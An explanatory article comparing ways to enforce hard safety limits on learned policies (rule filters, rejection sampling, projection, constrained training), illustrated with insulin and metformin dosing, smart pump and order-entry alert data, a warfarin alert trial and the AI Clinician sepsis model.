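# Hard safety limits on learned policies: rule filters, rejection sampling and constrained optimisation

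## What it means to put a hard limit on a learned policy

A learned policy is a function, fitted to data, that takes information about a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Researchers have built such policies to suggest insulin doses, choose treatment for patients with sepsis, move robot arms and hold small drones steady. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The reward usually measures success on average, so a policy with an excellent average can still occasionally propose a dangerous action. The risk grows in situations unlike those in its training data.

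For this reason engineers often put a separate mechanism between the policy and the world. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control in machines, describes an arrangement in which the policy only proposes an action and an independent mechanism decides whether it goes ahead. Even when the policy is a neural network with millions of parameters, which no one can read line by line, the limit may be a single comparison of two numbers. A pharmacist, for example, can check a maximum dose without knowing how the network arrived at its proposal, and the limit doesn't change when developers retrain the network.

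Such limits come in three main forms: fixed rules that pass or block each action, repeated sampling until the policy produces an acceptable action, and constrained optimisation, applied either to each action or to the policy during training.

### Policy, state and permitted set

In insulin dosing, for example, the state s is the information the policy acts on: the latest glucose reading, the patient's weight and kidney function, and the doses of the past few hours. The action a is the number of units to give now. The policy π(a | s) gives a probability distribution over the possible doses in that state, and the dose it proposes is sampled from that distribution. Some policies are deterministic, so they always propose the same dose in a given state.

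The permitted set, C(s), holds the actions that the constraints allow in state s. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) requires every state to have a non-empty permitted set and the system to execute only actions in that set. It assumes nothing about the set's shape, which suits medicine, where tablets come in a few strengths and the permitted doses therefore have gaps between them. *Guardian* (2025) defines the same set with a yes-or-no rule g(s, a), so that C(s) contains every action a for which g(s, a) = 1.

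The set C(s) can change a good deal with s. Metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes, leaves the body through the kidneys, and in patients with failing kidneys it can contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (2016) bars the drug when the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is below 30 mL per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. The eGFR is an estimate, usually from a blood test, of how fast the kidneys filter blood. For a patient with an eGFR of 25, C(s) contains only a dose of zero. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* (Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance that allows up to 1000 mg a day for a patient already on the drug whose eGFR has fallen to 40. For a patient with healthy kidneys, C(s) is wider still.

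### Hard and soft, action and outcome

The metformin rule is a hard constraint because no benefit to the patient's blood sugar justifies an exception when eGFR is below 30. It is also an action constraint because it restricts the prescription itself, and a program can check it before the patient takes the drug.

The American Diabetes Association's standards set a different sort of limit. For most adults who wear a continuous glucose monitor, *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (Professional Practice Committee, 2024) recommends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. This is an outcome constraint, since it applies to the effects of the doses. It is also soft, because some time below 70 is acceptable and a patient who exceeds the allowance gets a gentler treatment plan. Four per cent of a day is just under an hour, but over a fortnight the same average could come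 from an hour each day or one stretch of thirteen hours. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mathematically between this kind of limit, a bound on the expected total cost, and a bound that every single step must respect.

The two distinctions give four combinations. The FDA label also advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, which restricts the action but leaves the prescriber some discretion. A rule that glucose must never fall below 54 mg/dL would be a hard limit on an outcome. This combination is by far the most difficult to enforce, because the outcome can't be read off the dose and the enforcing mechanism has to forecast it. A predictive filter does this with a model. The version that *Physical AI* describes passes a command only if a backup plan exists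 that respects every limit along the way and ends in a safe region. Many papers call such a filter a shield.

A forecast is only as reliable as its model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) formally requires the model's range of predicted results to include everything that can really happen, though the model itself may be simpler than reality. This is a reasonable requirement for a robot with known motors and a known payload, but it is hard to meet for a person who has just eaten an unrecorded meal.

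*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases in which one violation is catastrophic, and accepts soft limits where they express a preference or the system can recover from a violation. It recommends using both, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter when the policy acts.

### What each method does with a proposal

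The methods are easiest to compare as operations on the dose that the policy proposes.

- A **rule filter** checks the proposal against fixed, written rules. It passes a permitted dose unchanged and substitutes a fallback action for a forbidden one, such as giving no dose or calling a clinician.
- **Rejection sampling** discards a forbidden dose and draws again from the same policy, until a permitted dose turns up.
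- **Projection** moves a forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one, which a computer finds by solving a small optimisation problem.
- **Constrained training** leaves the proposal alone and changes the policy, by training it to earn as much reward as possible while an expected cost stays below a limit.

Masking, a related method, removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. With a short list of discrete actions, it sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Plain rejection sampling produces exactly the same distribution by trial and error. It has the advantage of needing no list, because, as Hung and colleagues point out, the program only has to test whether a given action is permitted.

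Run-time methods act on each proposal, so they can in principle enforce a limit every time. Constrained training lacks this property. Hung and colleagues note that the usual methods keep the long-term expected cost under a threshold but do not enforce limits on actions at every step. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method aimed at zero violations, reports that under hard constraints some existing methods keep violating the limit, while others stay safe by giving up nearly all task performance.

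### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In some state, a policy proposes insulin doses that follow a Normal distribution with a mean of 6 units and a standard deviation of 2, written Normal(6, 2). About two thirds of the proposed doses are between 4 and 8 units. The hospital caps a single dose at 8 units for most patients and at 3 units for patients with kidney failure.

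The cap is lower because the kidneys clear insulin from the body, so a standard dose acts more strongly when they fail. *Insulin Requirement Profiles of Short-Term Continuous Subcutaneous Insulin Infusion Therapy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommendation from Duke University Medical Center to cut insulin by 30%, 50% and 60% in the last three stages of chronic kidney disease. *Managing Diabetes in Patients Hospitalized in Internal Medicine Units* describes a randomised trial in inpatients with an eGFR of 45 or less, in which halving the standard daily dose reduced the risk of low blood sugar without worsening glucose control. A cap of 3 is half of this policy's mean.

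The acceptance probability is the chance that one draw from the policy is permitted. For a Normal distribution, it follows from the distance between the cap and the mean, measured in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the area under the standard Normal curve to the left of z.

Cap of 8: Φ((8 − 6) / 2) = Φ(1) = 0.841

Cap of 3: Φ((3 − 6) / 2) = Φ(−1.5) = 0.067

Under the general cap, then, the policy proposes a permitted dose about five times in six. Under the cap for kidney failure it does so about once in fifteen. The table gives the results of the three run-time methods, with "no dose, call a clinician" as the filter's fallback. (The arithmetic leaves in the curve's small tail below zero, about 0.1% of proposals, which a real program would also have to exclude.)

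| Method | Cap of 8 units | Cap of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 84.1% of doses unchanged, 15.9% replaced by no dose; mean 4.6 units | 6.7% unchanged, 93.3% replaced by no dose; mean 0.1 units |
| Rejection sampling | All doses spread out below the cap; mean 5.4 units | All doses spread out below the cap; mean 2.1 units |
| Projection | 84.1% unchanged, 15.9% exactly 8 units; mean 5.8 units | 6.7% unchanged, 93.3% exactly 3 units; mean 2.9 units |

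Suppose the policy proposes 6 units for a patient with kidney failure. The filter gives nothing and calls someone. Rejection sampling discards the 6 and keeps drawing until it gets an allowed dose, such as 2.3, which takes about fifteen draws in all on average. Projection gives 3, the closest allowed dose.

All three respect the cap, but they treat the patient quite differently. Under the lower cap, the filter has in effect switched the policy off, which is sensible if a clinician comes but dangerous otherwise. Rejection sampling keeps the policy's relative preferences among the permitted doses, but those doses come from the far end of its distribution, where it put little probability and its training may have taught it little. Rejection sampling can also fail with a deterministic policy, because one that always proposes 6 units never produces a permitted dose, however many times the program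 samples it.

Projection concentrates doses at the cap. Krasowski and colleagues show that, in general, projection moves every forbidden part of the policy's distribution onto the boundary of the permitted set, where it forms a spike. In the example, 93.3% of patients with kidney failure would get exactly 3 units, whether the policy had proposed 3.1 or 9. The cap was meant to be the most a patient should ever get, but it has become the usual dose. If the right cap was 2.5, nearly all of these patients would get too much. A method that spreads doses below the cap is less sensitive to such a mistake, though under rejection sampling some patients would still get more than 2.5.

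Constrained training would instead change the Normal(6, 2) itself. Suppose the designers tolerate 5% of doses above 3 units for patients with kidney failure. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean would have to drop below zero to meet that target, so training would have to reduce the standard deviation too. A Normal(2, 0.6) would meet the target and be far better for these patients than the original, but 4.8% of its doses would still exceed the limit.

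### Four conditions of a run-time guarantee

A check at the moment of action can keep every executed action inside C(s). For this to protect the patient, the rule must capture the hazard, its inputs must be correct, every route to the patient must pass through the check, and a permitted action must exist. In machine control, the safety certificate in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) likewise holds only as long as the assumptions about operating conditions do.

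A rule often covers only part of a hazard. A cap of 8 units of insulin per dose allows three doses of 7 units within an hour, because each dose is under the cap. To catch this, the rule would have to count the insulin still active from earlier doses. A rule for metformin can have the same gap. Besides setting an eGFR limit, the FDA tells prescribers to stop the drug at or before an X-ray procedure with iodinated contrast dye if the patient has a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure. A program that checks only for an eGFR below 30 would allow metformin for such a patient on the day of the procedure, and its log would show no violation.

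The inputs can be wrong even when nobody makes a typing error. Traiwanatham and colleagues calculated kidney function from the records of 46,788 Thai patients with diabetes, applying five standard equations to the same blood tests. Of the 30,805 patients on metformin, 180 (0.6%) fell below the limit of 30 under one equation and 1,140 (3.7%) under another. The FDA label does not specify an equation, and without direct measurements of filtration the researchers could not determine which one was most accurate.

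Inputs also go out of date. The label requires an eGFR at least once a year, so the value a program reads may be many months old. *Physical AI* describes a stricter practice for robots, in which every batch of proposed commands has an expiry time, after which the system withholds the batch unless a new check confirms it.

In the invented example, suppose a patient's record omits their kidney failure, so the software applies the cap of 8 units. All three methods enforce that cap correctly, but it is too high for this patient. The rule filter passes the 77% of proposals that lie between 3 and 8 units, all of which are too high. With rejection sampling, 92% of the final doses are too high, and with projection, 93% are.

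A dose cap in the software that recommends insulin doses does not limit doses given in other ways, such as with a pump's manual button or a nurse's syringe. In computer security, a checkpoint without such gaps is called a reference monitor. The control *AC-25* on csf.tools requires this monitor to be tamperproof, to operate on every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A short list of dose limits can meet the size requirement far more easily than a neural network can. Whether every dose passes through the check depends on how the hospital works, so the rule alone cannot guarantee it.

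Lastly, the limit must leave at least one permitted action. Hung and colleagues assume this when they define C(s) as non-empty. A cap on a drug dose always permits a dose of zero, but going without insulin is dangerous for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost none. A set that contains only "no dose" may therefore leave the patient without a safe option, so the choice of fallback deserves as much care as the limit.

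A hard limit also has to hold at later steps, because an action that is harmless now can lead to a state with no safe way out. Krasowski and colleagues prove that a system can stay safe if it starts in a verified state, and they count an action as verified only if a safe action will be available afterwards. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) repeatedly deletes states that have no safe action until every remaining state has one, then restricts the controller to actions that avoid the deleted states.

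### Coverage and over-blocking

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the constraints, as written, catch. For the patient with the unrecorded kidney failure, doses above 3 units are harmful, and 93.3% of the policy's proposals exceed that level. The cap of 8 units stops 15.9% of all proposals, so coverage is 15.9 / 93.3, or 17%, even though the software always enforces the cap. Projection would reduce the stopped proposals only to 8 units, which is still harmful.

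Over-blocking means stopping actions that would have been safe or necessary. Suppose another patient with kidney failure could safely take 5 units. The cap of 3 then has complete coverage, because it catches every harmful proposal, but it also stops the 24% of proposals that lie between 3 and 5 units, nearly four fifths of all the safe ones. Data from Feng and colleagues suggest that over-blocking is a real concern. Among their 150 patients on insulin pumps, those with the worst kidneys still needed 0.58 units per kilogram a day, against 0.74 in those with the best. That is about a fifth less, a much smaller reduction than the cuts of 50% and 60% in the recommendation they cite.

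An old US limit on metformin kept a useful drug from people it would not have harmed. Until 2016, the drug's label relied on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and strongly advised against metformin for some patients with reduced kidney function. The FDA then reviewed the published studies, concluded that patients with mild impairment and some with moderate impairment could take it safely, and required a new label based on eGFR. Traiwanatham and colleagues also cite evidence that stopping metformin because of an eGFR threshold alone may be associated with higher mortality or cardiovascular risk in advanced kidney disease, though their own study did not follow patient outcomes.

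A cautious safety check will block some safe actions. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the check may wrongly forbid a safe action but must never permit an unsafe one, so the verified actions are always a subset of the safe ones. How many safe actions it blocks depends on how much the designers know. A precise model of a small drone leaves most safe actions available, while a cautious model of a sick patient might leave hardly any.

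Three questions apply to each method in the eight cases ahead, six from medicine and two from robotics and control. The first is whether the method enforces the limit every time, with a stated probability, or only on average, and what assumptions that guarantee depends on. The second is how many harmful actions it blocks, and how many acceptable ones it blocks along with them. The third is how the method fails. It may leave a patient untreated, allow a dose at the very edge of the permitted range, or let through a harmful order that breaks no rule.

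## Dose limits and order checks on human prescribers

Hospitals have run rule filters for decades, with a person in place of the learned policy. When a doctor orders a drug or a nurse sets an infusion rate, software checks the choice against written limits before the drug reaches the patient. Much of the best field data on coverage and over-blocking comes from these systems.

Clinicians differ from learned policies in ways that affect how well these figures apply to the policies. A blocked clinician can phone a colleague, explain why this patient is an exception, or work around the software, but a learned policy can do these things only if its designers allow it. Clinicians also misplace decimal points and confuse one drug with another, while a neural network's mistakes may follow quite different patterns. However, the rules have the same gaps whether a clinician or a learned policy proposes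 the dose.

### Limits inside an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate, usually into a vein. A "smart" pump also has a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits that the hospital chooses (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020, in *Making Healthcare Safer III*). The nurse selects the drug and enters the rate, and the pump checks the rate against that drug's limits. If the rate breaks a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can dismiss, so the limit is a soft constraint whose only penalty is an extra button press. If the rate breaks a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a different rate.

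Nurses can also run the pump in basic mode, where they enter a rate without using the library and none of the library's limits apply. A nurse who reaches a hard limit can therefore get around it by switching to basic mode.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All came from one pump platform, and the researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Nurses used the drug library for 96% of infusions overall and for 73% in the lowest set of records. Besides applying the two kinds of limit, these pumps warn when a nurse changes a running infusion by more than a set percentage.

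| Alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Most of these overrides may well have been correct. Nurses often have to adjust a drug in large steps until the patient responds, and each step can set off an alert. It isn't possible to tell from the records which overrides were mistakes. Hard limits produced 8% of the alerts but 68% of the 425,898 events that the researchers counted as corrections. That share is somewhat inflated, because the count includes every hard-limit alert, even if the nurse then switched to basic mode.

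Other hospitals use the library much less. Hughes, Cole and Tims (2024), in *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps*, describe a children's hospital where use started at 46%. Narváez-Martínez (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, found use of between 65% and 80% in the first year in Bogotá.

Staff often bypass the drug library because of problems with the library itself. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11–16% of infusions in basic mode, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they were giving. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes departments that bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because staff found its limits too tight. Limits that block too much can therefore reduce coverage,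 since a nurse who bypasses the library to avoid one bad limit also loses the good ones. At the children's hospital, updating the library raised its use more than any other measure.

Even when a pump's drug library is in use, its limits can miss a harmful rate. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of limits for a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki before the unit adopted them. The researchers set most upper limits at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with both correct doses and deliberate errors. None of the correct doses caused an alert. The pumps gave alerts for all 32 tenfold errors, but for only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another drug, the pumps gave alerts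 in 24 of 98 cases.

A dose limit catches doses that are too high for almost anyone but misses many that are too high only for a particular patient. For example, the usual range of fentanyl, a strong opioid, for a full-term baby is 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so the limit is 2.2. If a baby who should get 0.5 is mistakenly given twice that, the limit misses the error, since 1.0 is a normal dose for another baby. A lower limit would catch more of these errors, but it would also block correct doses for babies who need 2. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits, because intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum.

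### Checks when the doctor orders

Order-entry software acts earlier, when a doctor types the prescription. It can check more than a pump can, because it has access to the patient's record. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) separates checks that need only the drug orders from checks that also need facts about the patient. (CPOE stands for computerised physician order entry, and Leapfrog is an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety.)

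A dose check compares the amount ordered with a safe range for a single dose or a whole day, and should catch a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin. An interaction check looks up pairs of drugs in a table, and the same kind of table can screen a drug list written by a language model. An allergy check compares the new drug, and often its whole class, with the patient's recorded allergies. A kidney function check reads laboratory results and should warn a doctor who orders the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a patient with severe kidney failure.

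Leapfrog tests whether these checks work in practice. Hospital staff enter fictitious patients into their own record system, and a clinician then orders drugs for them and notes how the software responds. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the harmful orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of harmful orders that produce an alert, a warning or a block, so a warning that the doctor dismisses counts as much as a block.

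Classen and colleagues found that the average score across 2,314 hospitals rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Basic checks, such as those for allergies, interactions and single doses, improved from 69.8% to 85.6%. Advanced checks, most of which need laboratory results, diagnoses or the patient's age, improved from 29.6% to 46.1%. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) studied 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and found that checks against laboratory results, including kidney function, caught 52% of harmful orders.

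The weak scores could mean that nobody has written the necessary rules, or that hospitals haven't switched them on. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* by running one version of the test on Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, with every alert enabled. They compared the result with the 2018 scores of hospitals using the same product. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span. The comparison leaves out laboratory checks, which the company could not test.

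| Harmful order | Caught with all rules on | Caught in hospitals, average |
|---|---|---|
| Known allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
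| All types | 94% | 65.7% |

For most types of error, the rules existed but hospitals had turned them off or set them too loosely. Medi-Span lets each hospital choose how severe an interaction must be before an alert appears, and how far a dose may exceed the recommended one. Hospitals using the same rules scored from 24% to 100%. Incomplete or outdated patient records explain some of the gap. Medi-Span has rules for drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the record, and without it the alert cannot appear.

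Scores have risen to about 75% in recent tests, although Leapfrog changed the content and scoring in 2020, so the comparison with earlier years is rough. Scores still vary widely. Co and colleagues report that, in the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one health system scored between 26% and 89% despite using the same record software and drug rules.

TechTarget's *Leapfrog* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's order-entry standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. The standard requires alerts on at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), so a hospital can pass even if its software misses 40% of them.

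Hospitals also miss some of the deadliest orders. Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*, followed 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. The share of potentially fatal orders that triggered an alert rose only from 78.8% to 83.0%, so about one in six still produced no warning.

### Why hospitals switch alerts off

More alerts would improve the score, but doctors already dismiss most of the ones they get. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of order-entry alerts. A common reason is that the alert is irrelevant to the patient. After enough irrelevant alerts, a doctor may start to dismiss warnings without reading them, a habit known as alert fatigue.

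Overrides can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the software gives an alert for 78% of harmful interactions, the hospital average in the table, and doctors override those alerts as often as any others. The check then stops about 40% of harmful orders if the override rate is 49%, and about 3% if it is 96%. Doctors probably override the most serious warnings less often than this assumes, but the test score doesn't measure whether they do.

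Leapfrog's test includes some orders that should not trigger a warning, such as the common blood-pressure drugs hydrochlorothiazide and captopril together. In the 2020 study by Co and colleagues, hospitals that gave alerts on at least one of these orders scored about 3 percentage points higher overall. Some hospitals may therefore have scored higher by warning about more orders of all kinds.

Order-entry systems can still reduce errors. Leapfrog's factsheet cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which errors fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days after the hospital introduced such a system. The researchers credited structured order forms as well as the checks. A form that offers only sensible doses can prevent an error without any alert.

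### The trial of a near-hard stop

An obvious remedy for doctors ignoring warnings is to remove the button that dismisses them. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. They chose the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and make bleeding much more likely. The rule was a good candidate for strict enforcement. Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that the pair was among "the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter.

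HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the intervention group, whenever a clinician ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. The clinician could proceed by entering the only approved reason, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia (a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems), or by phoning the pharmacy to bypass the software. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

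The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. The strict rule was about four times as effective by this measure. However, the count may understate what usual practice achieved, because a pharmacist's call could take longer than ten minutes to change an order. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing an override button, because the control group's safeguard was a phone call.

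More seriously, the measure counted a success even when a patient needed both drugs and the doctor gave up on ordering them. This was a real possibility because about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, and the combination was justified for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV.

Four patients in the intervention group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm, but the hospitals' ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months.

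The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the strict alert was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It approved the trial only on the condition that someone monitor patients for harm, so that the trial could be stopped early. The monitoring was meant to protect the control group, but the problem appeared in the group that received the alert.

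For every 100 alerts, the near-hard stop led clinicians to drop about 44 more orders than under usual practice, and it delayed urgent treatment for about two patients. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds the dropped orders would have caused, which can't be determined from the number of dropped orders. A hospital could reasonably accept two short delays to prevent one fatal bleed. The delays would be harder to defend if most of the 44 patients could have taken the drugs safely with closer blood-test monitoring, which is how doctors manage the combination when a patient needs it.

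Leapfrog takes the second view in its 2025 guidance. It recommends an alert for this pair but no hard stop, and reserves hard stops for the few orders whose risk always outweighs their benefit. One example is an order to inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spinal fluid, which can kill the patient. As Co and colleagues describe, some hospitals block such orders without an alert by offering doctors only the intravenous route, a form of masking applied to human prescribers. This does not add to alert fatigue, and it blocks no necessary care because no patient needs vincristine in the spine.

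## Sepsis treatment: safety limits added during training

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organ failure. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They still disagree about the right doses. A fixed maximum dose is of limited use because giving nothing can be as dangerous as giving too much. Several groups have instead tried to build safety limits into a policy's training.

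### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from an American teaching hospital. They selected 17,083 admissions and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. They grouped similar patient conditions into a finite set of states and sorted doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and a patient's total return could range from −100 to +100.

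The program could not try out doses on patients, so it learned from doctors' past treatment decisions, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The researchers used records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals to estimate the learned policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

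This reward did not refer to any particular dose, so it penalised a plainly dangerous decision only if patients who had received that treatment later died more often. *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), written by two of the researchers, describes a later safety review with engineers at York. One of the engineers, Yan Jia, pointed out that the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The article compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

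### Four hazardous scenarios and a penalty

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) responded with four rules drawn from expert opinion and the medical literature. The rules use mean arterial pressure (MAP), which is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure (CVP), which is measured near the heart and is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

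| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
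| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

All four are action constraints, so a run-time filter could have enforced them, but the researchers built them into training instead. They subtracted 30 points from the reward for every recorded decision that fitted a scenario. They had found by trial and error that 30 was enough to change the policy. They then retrained the model with Q-learning, which uses recorded treatments and outcomes to estimate Q(s, a), the long-run return from taking action a in state s. The new policy recommends the action with the highest estimate.

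| Who decides | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

(The clinicians' counts for the separate scenarios add up to 22,489, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios.)

Festor and colleagues report that the retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, but more than half of that reduction was already present in the original model. Adding the penalty removed 1,150 hazardous decisions, or 5.7% of those the original model made.

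### Why the penalty leaves a residue

A penalty lowers the score of a hazardous action without forbidding it. The policy still chooses the action whenever

Q(s, hazardous) − 30 > Q(s, best alternative)

where both values are the estimates without the penalty. (This ignores penalties at later steps.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model expects a return of 60 from leaving a patient untreated and 45 from a low dose of vasopressor. The penalty cuts the 60 to 30, so the policy switches to the vasopressor. If the model expects only 20 from the vasopressor, the untreated option still wins by 30 to 20.

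The records could easily produce gaps of that size. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with less organ failure and low lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Many of these patients would probably have survived anyway. A program that learns from outcomes can therefore overestimate the benefit of leaving low blood pressure untreated.

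Grouping patients into states may contribute to the remaining violations, if the retrained model kept that grouping. Suppose a third of the patients in one state have a MAP below 55. The average penalty for withholding treatment in that state is only 10 points, and the policy gives the same advice to everyone in it. A much larger penalty would overcome this, but it would also discourage the policy from withholding treatment in the other two thirds, to whom the rule doesn't apply.

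A run-time block on the same four scenarios would, by construction, eliminate all 18,929 hazardous recommendations. Some actions would always remain available, since even scenarios B and D together rule out only nine of the 25. The program could choose the highest-rated remaining action, which is a form of masking. The fallback could not be "no dose", because scenarios A and C forbid it.

The block would guarantee compliance with only these four rules. Festor and colleagues list other hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving rapid fluids to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

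### When clinicians break the rule

Clinicians broke scenario A's rule in 53.7% of the cases where it applied. Some of these decisions were surely mistakes. Festor and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, so they suspect other causes, such as time pressure and scarce resources.

They also accept that some dying patients remained in the data. A doctor may have good reason not to treat low blood pressure at the end of life, but if the record contains only the untreated pressure and the death, the decision looks like negligence. Such cases inflate the count of hazardous decisions and distort the training. The rule in Scenario B similarly makes no exception for patients with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors sometimes raise deliberately because the arteries there have narrowed.

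The rule itself may also be wrong. Doctors have no agreed threshold for dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians broke the rule more often with patients who were otherwise fairly well, which suggests they were knowingly tolerating a low reading. Comparing the outcomes of treated and untreated patients would not settle the question, because the two groups differed in how ill they were to begin with. The researchers did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions.

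Scenario B's rule would therefore work better as a hard limit than scenario A's. It agrees with clinicians 97.5% of the time, so a block would seldom overrule them. A block on scenario A would contradict them in more than half of cases, 15,630 decisions in all. If even a tenth of those decisions were right, the block would be wrong more than 1,500 times. This matters less if the software only makes recommendations, because doctors can ignore bad ones. If it controlled the drugs, the block would force treatment on patients whose doctors had decided against it. In the Philadelphia trial of warfarin alerts, the ethics board stopped a much better-founded rule over four delayed treatments.

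### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has followed

Festor and colleagues estimated the original policy's value at 99.5, the retrained policy's at 90 and the clinicians' at 0. The retrained policy's lower value doesn't necessarily mean that it treats patients worse than the original, because its reward subtracts penalties and the original's doesn't. The gap of 9.5 points is about a third of a single penalty, so occasional penalties could explain all of it.

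The figures are hard to believe as forecasts of survival. If returns ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, as in the 2018 model, a value of 99.5 would mean that about one patient in 400 dies, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients die. In the 2018 selection from the same database, 18.9% of patients had died by 90 days.

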